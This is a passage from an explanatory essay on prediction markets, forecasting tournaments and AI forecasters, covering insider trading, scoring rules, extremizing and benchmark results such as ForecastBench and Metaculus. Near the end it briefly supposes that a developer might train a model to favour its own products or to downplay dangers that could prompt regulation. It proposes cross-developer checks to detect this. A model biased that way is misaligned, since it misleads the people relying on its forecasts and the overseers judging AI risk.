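*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from contradictory prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Some of the profit came from complete sets of outcome shares that cost more or less than $1, and the rest came from conflicting prices in logically related markets.

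Suppose "Team A wins" trades at 35 cents and "Team A wins by at least two goals" at 40. These prices can't both be probabilities, since the team can't win by two goals without winning. A trader can buy Yes in the first market for 35 cents and No in the second for 60. The pair costs 95 cents and pays $2 if the team wins by exactly one goal and $1 otherwise.

Traders earned the $40 million by removing the contradictions. It was at most about 1% of volume, since the presidential market alone traded more than $3.6 billion. The figure excludes contradictions that nobody removed, which are more worrying. These are likely to be common between platforms, where two contracts that look identical may have different rules, as they did for Venezuela's election.

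### Insiders and the Maduro trades

Shortly before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a Polymarket trader bet that he would soon be out of power, and made more than $400,000. The timing led to allegations that the trader knew about the raid in advance. By March, the economist Rajiv Sethi wrote in *Imperfect Information* that insider trading on prediction markets was becoming too common to be newsworthy.

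Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information, because it should make prices more accurate. This is right, though incomplete. If someone who knows about a raid buys shares, the price moves in the correct direction.

How much the public gains depends on when the insider buys. An insider who wants to make money will buy quietly, often at the last moment, to keep the price low. A week before the deadline on February 28, 2026, Polymarket priced a US strike on Iran by that date at 17 cents and Khamenei's departure at 1.9 cents, according to Mancino and colleagues. Both happened. If any insiders were trading by then, their trades had given the public very little warning.

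A larger price movement would have been more informative and also more dangerous. Maduro's guards could read Polymarket, and a jump from 5 to 60 cents the night before the raid might have gotten soldiers killed. A market on secret military operations pays people to leak them. It may also tempt an official to change the date of an operation to suit a bet.

The insider's profit comes from whoever sold the shares. Besides being unfair, this could drive away the traders who make research profitable. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) looked for this effect in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets, which depend on one person or company, than in broad ones. Yet in single-name markets the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider, and market makers earned twice as much per contract.

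Market makers lost money to insiders, but they covered those losses with money from bettors who bought too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly ended in No. So insiders haven't driven liquidity away from Kalshi's popular markets. A question about an obscure government decision attracts few such bettors, and one suspected insider might be enough to make its only market maker leave.

Insiders don't always trade. Rahman and colleagues saw no obvious sign of insider trading in the HBO market, although the film's crew knew the answer. The director had told the crew not to bet.

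### What volume can show

The evidence that thinly traded markets have less accurate prices is surprisingly weak. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi's contracts into fifths by volume. They estimated that contracts with a closing price of 5 cents won about 2.8% of the time in the quietest fifth and 3.5% in the busiest. Accurate prices would have meant 5% in both, so the busiest markets were only slightly better. Clinton and Huang found no link between volume and accuracy once they accounted for the type of question. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found no visible link between the number of trades and the Brier score in 1,019 markets.

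That last study also found better scores in markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which usually means poor liquidity. It suggests that specialists dominate some niche markets. A study of Polymarket accounts, covered by The Jerusalem Post, supports the idea that who trades matters more than liquidity. Prices were closer to the outcome when skilled traders made up more of the activity. Profit was a poor guide to skill, because only 12% of the biggest winners beat a simulation of what luck would have earned them.

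Volume may still be linked to accuracy. Wash trades make some quiet markets look busy, which would hide a real link. People also trade most on questions that are hard to call, where even the best possible forecast gets a bad Brier score. Mancino and colleagues did find that a week before the end, 89% of their most heavily traded and widely held contracts were within 25 points of the outcome, against 71% of the rest. This could mean that attention helps, but a contract priced at 50 cents fails that test even if the price is fair, so it may only mean that the popular group contained more one-sided questions. All 679 contracts also came from Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets, so the comparison leaves out smaller ones.

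Volume is better evidence of how hard a price is to move. Tsang and Yang found that as trading grew over the ten months of Polymarket's presidential market, the effect of a given order on the price fell by more than 90%. The effects of Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades also faded faster in busier markets. Readers worried about a prank or a paid campaign are therefore better off with a busy market, after checking how much money is waiting in its order book. The outcomes of similar contracts at the same price and time to deadline are more useful than volume for judging whether a 70% price means a 70% chance.

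## Forecasting tournaments and how they compare with markets

Anyone who wants a probability for the mayor's re-election can ask people for one, but people with no money at stake may answer carelessly. Forecasting tournaments address this by scoring every answer, ranking the forecasters, and giving more weight to those who have done well before. In randomized experiments, this has worked about as well as a small market and sometimes better.

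### Scoring an honest forecast

The sponsor of a tournament picks the questions. Forecasters enter a probability for any they choose and can change it until the question closes. The organizer typically scores the forecast that stood on each day and averages the days. Suppose a question on whether the mayor will win is open for 100 days. Ana says 60% for the first 80 days and 90% for the last 20, and the mayor wins. Her score is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.13. If she had moved to 90% after day 50, she would have had a lower, better score of 0.085, so she has a reason to keep up with the news.

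The Brier score also rewards honesty, as the earlier example of exaggerating from 70% to 90% showed. In general, if Ana believes the chance is p and reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and Ana can't change it. The term (q − p)² is her penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

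Some scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. One example is scoring the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because someone who believes 70% would expect an error of 0.42 by saying 70%, but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. Someone who said 70% and was wrong loses 1.2 points, while someone who said 99% loses 4.6. *Automated Oracle*, a guide to automated forecasting, points out that one such mistake can dominate the total on a small set of questions. Cautious forecasters may therefore shade their answers toward 50%, even though honest answers score best on average.

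Organizers also have to adjust scores for question difficulty, or people could get good scores by answering only easy questions. Atanasov (2023) describes several corrections. The simplest compares each person's score with the other scores on the same question. The most complex uses a method from exam design to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

### The IARPA tournament

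The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored it. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, five university groups competed on 500 questions, such as whether a world leader would stay in power or which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a certain date.

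The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and gave them about two hours of psychological and political tests. It called the top 2% "superforecasters".

The superforecasters' combined forecasts reportedly beat those of the intelligence agencies by about 30%. Much of the information behind this figure is classified, so outsiders can't check how fair the comparison was. Most of the questions were also about geopolitical events within a few months, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to long-range questions about technology.

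### Turning many answers into one

The Good Judgment Project put a lot of work into combining its volunteers' forecasts. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) describe the three-step version they used in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*

1. Keep only the most recent 20% of the forecasts on a question, because older ones miss the latest news.
2. Give more weight to people with better past scores. Weights run from 0.1 for the worst forecaster to 1 for the best, and the project then raises them to the fourth power. A forecaster with an initial weight of 0.5 ends up with a sixteenth of the best forecaster's influence.
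3. Push the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing.

Extremizing raises the odds to a power. If the forecasters give the mayor an average chance of 70%, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, and odds of 3.56 to 1 mean a probability of 3.56/4.56, or about 78%. Dana and colleagues used a power of 2, which would give about 84%.

Reporting 78% can be reasonable even when the average forecaster said 70%. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all start at 50%. Ana sees a private poll, Ben learns about the mayor's plans for getting voters to the polls, and Chloe hears that the opponent is running out of money. Each piece of evidence alone would justify 70%. If the three pieces are independent, somebody who knew all of them would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7, and say 93%. The average is still 70%, because each person knows only a third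 of the evidence.

If all three had read the same poll, 70% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake. The right power therefore depends on how much information the forecasters have in common, which an organizer can't see directly.

A second justification is that people report their beliefs imprecisely. Someone who thinks an event is 95% likely can err by up to 95 points downward but only 5 upward, so careless answers pull the average toward the middle.

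The safest way to choose the power is to find which value would have worked best on earlier questions, as the Good Judgment Project did with the previous year's data. A new tournament has no past outcomes to use, but *Partial Information Framework* (2015) offers a method that doesn't need them. It models how people's information differs and uses that model to combine their forecasts.

Extremizing is least justified when forecasters have already pooled what they know or are overconfident. It didn't improve the market prices in Dana and colleagues' study, perhaps because traders could see one another's information in the price. It may improve Kalshi's political prices, though. When a is 0, Le's calibration equation from the previous section is the same correction with b as the power, and Le found a b well above 1 for those prices.

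### Randomized comparisons with markets

Ordinary comparisons between markets and surveys can mislead because the people who choose to trade may know more than the people who answer surveys. The Good Judgment Project could avoid this problem by randomly assigning its volunteers to markets or surveys.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports on more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some traded in a market with an order book, where the organizers ranked them by earnings. The others submitted probabilities in a "prediction poll", alone or in teams, and the organizers ranked them by Brier score. The study left out the superforecasters, so they can't explain the results.

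In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. The polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers weighted the team forecasts by recency and past accuracy and adjusted the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

A plain average of survey answers is probably less accurate than a market, so a sponsor who uses polls needs to do the statistical work too. The polls that beat the market were team polls, whose members could discuss the evidence, while traders learned from one another mainly through prices. Some of the polls' advantage may have come from the teamwork.

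Dana and colleagues removed another difference by using the same people for both methods. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market with 113 yes-or-no questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. Traders had to state their own probability estimate before placing an order, so the researchers could compare the market's prices with the traders' combined estimates.

| Forecast | Brier score |
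|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent fifth only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| Also extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of market price and extremized beliefs | 0.105 |

(The study adds up the errors on Yes and No, so its own figures are twice these.)

Most of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and giving more weight to skilled people. Extremizing added little. The fully processed beliefs had a better average score than the market prices, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

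The average of price and beliefs had the same score as the beliefs alone, but it beat the price more consistently, on 85% of the questions, which made its advantage over the price statistically significant (p = 0.004). The traders evidently had information that their trading had not put into the price.

Timing made a large difference:

| | First half of the question's life | Second half |
|---|---|---|
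| Market price | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Processed beliefs | 0.116 | 0.096 |

The beliefs also did better when the gap between bid and ask was wide. The study's regression implies that beliefs were the better forecast until about three months before the outcome in a market with no gap, and until about a month and a half before it in a market with a gap of 10 cents. The extremized beliefs were somewhat overconfident when a question was close to resolving, which suggests that a power of 2 was too strong by then.

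Dana and colleagues checked whether a lack of trading partners was the problem. Some traders had placed orders that nobody accepted, so their information never reached the price. But adding those traders' beliefs to the average didn't make it more accurate, so this doesn't seem to have been the cause.

### How thin the markets were

The markets in these experiments were tiny compared with Polymarket's. Dana and colleagues recorded about 37,000 completed trades on 113 questions, or about three trades per question per day. The ten most active people placed a third of all orders. Anyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, regardless of their results. The only rewards for trading well were a place on the leaderboard and a chance to become a superforecaster.

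The experiments therefore don't show that a prediction poll would beat a busy market with real money. Traders had no financial reason to pay for private opinion polls, as Théo did before the 2024 election, because everyone received the same $250. The researchers had also spent years improving how they combined poll forecasts, while they mostly used the market price without adjusting it.

But a sponsor with an obscure question probably can't get a busy market. Even on Polymarket, the median market traded only $3,542. For most policy questions, the realistic choice is between a poll and a thin market, which is close to what the experiments compared.

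Another limitation applies only to the 2019 study, whose traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs. Their beliefs may therefore have reflected information from the market. The study shows that asking traders what they think improves on the price alone, but it can't show that their answers would have been as good without a market to look at. The 2017 experiment is better evidence on that point because its forecasters worked separately from the market.

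Markets did better at predicting which scientific studies other researchers could replicate. *Predicting replicability* (2021) combined four projects and found that market prices were on the right side of 50% for 75 of 103 studies, against 68 for surveys. The markets' advantage was clearer when the paper measured the plain distance between forecast and outcome, but that is the improper rule described above, which favors extreme forecasts. The markets' forecasts were more extreme than the surveys', so their true advantage may be smaller than it looks.

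### Metaculus, Manifold and real money

The largest recent comparison appeared in PNAS in October 2026. Justin Dickerson and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, who had circulated an earlier version as *The knowability of the future*, analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Forecasts on all four platforms were well calibrated, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) reproduces in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study*, reports that forecasts were still too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

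Decker (2026) calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* and prefers Brier scores. But Brier scores can only be compared when they cover the same questions, and most questions differ between platforms.

In *Calibration City*, a programmer known as wasabipesto tried to solve this by linking 931 markets that covered the same events on different platforms. Kalshi scored best overall, but only by a few percent, and no platform was best on every topic. Metaculus was best on science, while Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports. The site scores forecasts from halfway through a market's life, which makes every platform look more accurate on questions that were practically settled by then. Many events also appeared on only some of the platforms. Still, if real money gave a large advantage on every kind of question, it should have shown up in these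 results.

Hypermind, a French-run site where people trade play money for modest prizes, is a stronger case for doing without stakes. Its founder, Servan-Schreiber (2026), reports in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* that it had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with topic-adjusted scores of 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. The sites' questions differed, and he concludes only that the three are in the same range. That conclusion seems fair, although he has an interest in the result.

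Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the IARPA project, has compared its paid superforecasters with Polymarket on identical questions. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, covers 25 interest-rate meetings at four central banks. The superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. Each meeting had three possible outcomes, so these scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions. The superforecasters were ahead on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but those days are far from independent, since one surprising decision can affect weeks of scores. The company also chose a topic on which its forecasters already had a strong record.

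These results are good evidence that forecasts can be accurate without real money behind them, but they don't establish whether tournaments or markets are better.

### Play money on Manifold

Manifold falls between a tournament and a market. People trade as they do on Polymarket, and anyone can open a question, as on Augur. But traders bet mana, a play currency. The site can supply an automated market maker with mana, so nobody has to lose dollars to give the first trader a price.

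This only partly solves Augur's problem of empty markets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) counted between 1,000 and 6,000 resolved Manifold questions a month in the second half of 2024. In every month, more than half had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some questions were personal, such as whether the question's author would lift weights that day. Manifold encourages people to bet on their own goals as motivation, which is a reasonable use of the site, but other people learn little from those forecasts.

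*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that forecasts improved as trading volume rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the improvement in the first 1,000. In markets that resolved a year later, prices from the first few days carried almost no information. A sponsor with a long-range question would have to wait for a useful forecast or find another way to get one early.

A critical post, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, compares Manifold's Brier score of 0.168 with 0.111 for Metaculus. Those figures come from different questions, so they are weak evidence that Metaculus is more accurate. The post has better evidence from a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which Manifold did worse than a simple average of forecasts from the same number of people. The post also found that Manifold's prices were too high on average, meaning that events happened less often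 than traders expected. Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades showed that play-money prices are also easy to disturb.

### What a forecast costs

Hypermind has paid €72,000 in prizes over 12 years for the 1,141 questions in its report, or about €63 a question. For comparison, Hanson's market maker at b = $1,000 could lose up to $693 on one yes-or-no question. Neither figure includes staff time for writing questions, deciding the answers and running the website, which may cost more than the prizes.

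Hiring forecasters with proven skill is more expensive. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He adds that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which should lower that cost.

Dana and colleagues' results suggest that a sponsor who already has a market could ask traders for their beliefs during only the first 30 days of each question, then use the price alone. This approach scored 0.109, slightly better than asking on a random half of all days, and needed far fewer answers.

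### Questions without gamblers

A tournament can produce a forecast from its first answer because forecasters don't need trading partners. It also avoids the no-trade problem, because Ben can give his probability without wondering why Ana wants to sell.

The sponsor can therefore choose questions for their usefulness. IARPA asked whether Myanmar would announce that work on the Myitsone Dam would resume, and whether India or Brazil would get a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Neither question seems likely to attract many gamblers. Intelligence agencies have another reason to prefer polls for secret questions, because so few people have the clearance to take part that a market would have very little liquidity.

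Tournament forecasters can also write down their reasons. A trader who has found a good argument usually wants to buy before sharing it, since sharing it moves the price. Members of a tournament team improve their joint score by sharing arguments early. These reasons may be more useful to a decision-maker than the probability. For example, if three good forecasters all say that a treaty depends on one senator, a diplomat can focus on persuading that senator.

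### Prizes that reward bad forecasts

The lack of trading also means that tournaments pay poorly. The fall Metaculus Cup has a prize pool of $5,000, with another $2,500 if the site's combined forecast beats that of a guest, Kiko Llaneras (Metaculus, 2026). The spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants. If as many enter in the fall, the $5,000 pool will average $4.42 per person, too little to justify commissioning a private poll.

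Prizes can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. Suppose 20 people enter a tournament with five questions and a single prize for the best score. They all believe that each event has a 70% chance of happening and that the events are independent. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each person a 5% chance of winning the prize.

Now suppose Ana reports 100% on all five. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.30. But there is about a 17% chance that all five events happen, in which case she gets a perfect score and wins outright. Lying more than triples her chance of winning the prize. The organizer may also mistake her luck for skill and give her forecasts more weight next time.

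Asking more questions makes this kind of gamble less likely to succeed. Organizers can also spread the prize money, as Hypermind does by paying its best traders in proportion to their profits. But if only the top few win prizes, people near the bottom still have little to lose by taking risks.

Panels are often small too. Only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup forecast more than 75% of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026). Metaculus also uses teams of professionals, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes one with ten members. Ten good forecasters may be enough for an accurate average, but they can easily share a mistake if they all read the same newspapers.

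Tournaments also react slowly to news. When a television station reports the mayor's victory, the fastest trader can make money within seconds, while a tournament forecaster who updates the next morning loses only one day's score out of 100. This difference may help explain why market prices caught up with stated beliefs in the second half of Dana and colleagues' questions.

Finally, a tournament lasts only as long as a sponsor pays for it. A market can fund itself through trading fees if it attracts enough gamblers, but a tournament on subjects such as dams and treaties needs a government, company or foundation that wants the answers. The sponsor can also drop a question when the forecast becomes embarrassing, and there are no traders with money at stake to object.

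## AI systems as forecasters

Tournaments and thin markets both have too few participants. A question about a dam in Myanmar might attract ten forecasters or a single market maker, while an AI system can answer it in minutes and answer it again the next day. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with top human forecasters on typical tournament questions. They can make up for missing traders only if their forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't already reflect.

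### How an automated forecaster works

Most automated forecasters are language models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold". *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process.

The company Cassi AI built one of the most accurate AI forecasting systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For the mayor's election, it might look up recent polls and how often the city's mayors win second terms. It discards old or irrelevant results, and several models make forecasts from the rest. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

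Metaculus uses a much simpler method for its own bots. In a single prompt, it asks the model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a No or Yes answer. It also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

Developers can calibrate the system on resolved questions. If events it forecast at 70% happened 80% of the time, they can adjust its future 70% forecasts to 80%. This works only if the system made the original forecasts without access to the outcomes.

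### Old questions leak their answers

A model asked today who would win the 2022 World Cup will name Argentina with near certainty, because its training data includes reports of the final. Search can also leak the answer, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast*. Limiting a search to old pages doesn't fully solve this, since websites rewrite pages after publishing them.

Hindcast replays old Polymarket questions using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, saved at the time people wrote them. A model can read only what was archived before a chosen date, and every model tested was older than the questions. On 216 markets, searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179.

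These models were small and far behind the current best. The choice of markets also favored search, because the researchers kept only those where a program rated Reddit's support for the eventual outcome as strong. Live questions can't be selected this way because their outcomes aren't known yet.

*ForecastGym* (November 2026) saves search results while a question is still open and replays them later. Researchers can then change only the model, or only the search provider, and see what difference it makes. But a model trained after the event could still reproduce the outcome from its training data.

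Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents both leaks. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, does this, so Epoch AI sees no risk that the answers are in the training data. But results take time, and a new system has to spend 50 days on ForecastBench before it appears on the main leaderboard.

### Live results from 2026

In July 2026, Cassi's system led that leaderboard. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), as was the accuracy of systems from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). The institute had earlier measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that it would close in November 2026.

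This comparison uses old human forecasts, which superforecasters made in July 2024. The latest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for question difficulty. It planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

Metaculus runs a fairer test, in which bots and people answer the same questions at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", competes against the ten best bots, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. The score is roughly 100 times the logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros' probability. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

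| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson published the summer result on December 1. The remaining gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The best human forecasters may still be ahead of the best single bot, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

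On August 20, a bot called laertes was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, and two other bots were in the top five. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) cites this as a reason he changed his mind about AI forecasters. A year earlier, he had thought they were far from human performance. He now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

Scaffolds seem to matter a good deal. In the spring, Metaculus entered 65 bots that used its simple prompt with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of them reached the top ten. In November, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialized systems, which would make the scaffold's advantage short-lived.

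### Copying the market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market price as it stood ten days before their deadline. A system can therefore get a good score by repeating that price.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entries against the price they had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had already singled them out. ForecastBench converts its adjusted Brier scores to an index on which higher is better:

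| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did barely better than answering 50% to everything. With it, they would still have done better to submit it unchanged. This is a poor sign for sponsors whose questions have no market, although the baseline models lack the tools and scaffolds of the best systems. Metaculus's results are more encouraging because its bots couldn't see the forecasts they were competing with. (They may still have found prices for similar questions on other sites.)

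*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found no improvement as models grew. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models. Those results are from June, before Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions.

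Good Judgment Inc.'s *Not So Fast* gives an example of why AI forecasts should be independent of market prices. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung toward the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The company says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right, while an AI that follows market prices would have shifted with the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and picked a case that suits it, but the concern is reasonable. If ten systems start from Polymarket's price, averaging their forecasts with that price mostly counts the same information eleven times.

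### Bots on Polymarket and Kalshi

Automated traders already account for most trading volume on Polymarket. For *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (April 2026), Silverman, Popper and Patino analyzed every account active since the start of 2025. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded, or made at least 1,000 in total. By this definition, bots were 5% of accounts and 75% of trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

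Together these bots made $131 million, mostly in 823 accounts that earned more than $100,000 each, though most bots lost money. The definition counts very active people as bots and misses an AI that trades once a week. It also doesn't separate systems that research the news from simple programs that react to a price, so these figures don't show how much of the trading comes from AI forecasters.

Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor whose definition the analysis used, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots but lost money because they bought late and at bad prices. A trader who pays 97 cents for a share worth 95 cents will usually pick the winner and still lose on average. The bots' profits therefore don't seem to have come from better predictions.

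The winners also supply much of the liquidity. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues examined 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that successful traders tend to post offers, while unsuccessful ones accept them. Supplying liquidity and profiting from slower traders are therefore often the same activity. The top 1% of addresses that post offers account for 84.1% of the volume from posted offers, according to the *Polymarket-v1 Database*.

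*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) followed 275 five-minute Bitcoin contracts over about a day. Regular market makers gained $45,300 and ordinary traders lost $66,700. Over 91% of the market makers' profit came from holding underpriced shares until settlement, and the rest came from buying and selling before then. The paper also cites research showing that market makers sharply reduce their offers when one of these contracts is about to end and its result is still uncertain.

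Bots are most active in these short contracts. Dune, a blockchain data company, classified the accounts that accepted offers between mid-February and mid-March 2026. Automated accounts made up 55–62% of volume in five- and fifteen-minute markets and 45% in hourly ones. This liquidity is of little use for forecasting events such as treaties.

Kalshi has no public record of accounts, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable share. One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference, so such stories don't show what a typical AI trader earns.

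### What cheap research does for a thin market

In an earlier example, a trader wanted $5,000 for a week's research, which required a market maker with b at about $26,000 and a maximum loss of $18,000. If an AI system can do the same research for $5, the same calculation gives b = $26 and a maximum loss of $18. A foundation could then subsidize 1,000 questions for at most $18,000, instead of $18 million.

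This would largely solve the problem of paying for research, but it would leave the market very easy to manipulate. At b = $26, anyone could push the price from 50 to 80 cents for about $24. The foundation could also skip the market and pay the $5 directly. A subsidized market would still be useful if several competing systems had different information, because it would reward whichever one corrected the others.

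Direct forecasts make it practical to answer many more questions. At $5 each, answering 1,000 questions once would cost $5,000, and updating them every week for a year would cost $260,000. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasons from three companies' AI systems, beside forecasts from experts and Metaculus. Readers can use the reasons to check whether a forecast depends on a mistaken fact, which they can't do with a market price.

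AI systems can also answer conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins, with no bets to refund if the condition fails. Several companies offer this. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### When models make the same mistake

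Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel out, but similar models tend to make similar errors. If each forecast's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance only to 0.82σ², and averaging a thousand reduces it to 0.80σ². With a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten reduces it to 0.28σ². Ten different systems can therefore be much better than a thousand copies of one.

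Hindcast describes a shared error. Many of its entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always No. Models without search usually got this right. With search, they found excited Reddit posts by fans and treated them as evidence for Yes. Across eight models, search caused a net loss of 31 correct answers on entertainment questions.

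Adding more bots can also make a forecast worse because many of them are bad. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while the team of the top ten scored −0.26. Combining a few accurate systems that make different mistakes is better. The developer of the spring's best open-source bot included the model Grok partly because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

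Shared errors are harder to notice in a market. A hundred accounts running the same model could look like a hundred independent traders, much as Théo's four accounts made one man's opinion look like several people's.

### Distant events and the developers' own progress

Nearly all the evidence for AI forecasters comes from questions that resolve within months, so it doesn't show how well they can forecast events in 2035. Metaculus's spring questions had all resolved by May, and in Hindcast the typical forecast was made 23 days before the market closed. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them almost settled.

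The usual methods may also be a poor fit for unprecedented events. Metaculus's advice to favor the status quo is sensible for most questions, but it will do badly when the past is a poor guide, as with AI. Earlier this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, in 2026. AI did solve one. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander says these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

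A model's training data ends before its own release, so it may underestimate what systems like itself can do unless it finds newer information through search. Its developer also has an interest in some of the answers. Metaculus's spring tournament included a question on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15, and some of the bots answering it ran on OpenAI's models. A company could, deliberately or not, train a model to be optimistic about its products or to play down dangers that might lead to regulation. To check for this bias, a sponsor could ask models from several developers the same questions about each company, then see whether each model's errors favored its own developer.

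## Why questions about advanced AI are hard to trade and score

AI systems have made forecasts easy to produce, but somebody still has to check them, and forecasts about AI's future are among the hardest to check. Many of the questions won't resolve for a decade, and a few are about disasters that would leave nobody able to collect on a bet.

### AI questions on offer in late 2026

Real-money markets on AI are mostly about companies. By early November 2026, people had traded $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, about 90 times the volume of the median Polymarket market but less than a seven-hundredth of what people traded on Zelenskyy's suit. The favorite, a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, stood at 65.5%. Buying one Yes share and one No share in that range cost $1.056, but the pair could pay only $1, so even this fairly popular market had a wide gap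 between bid and ask.

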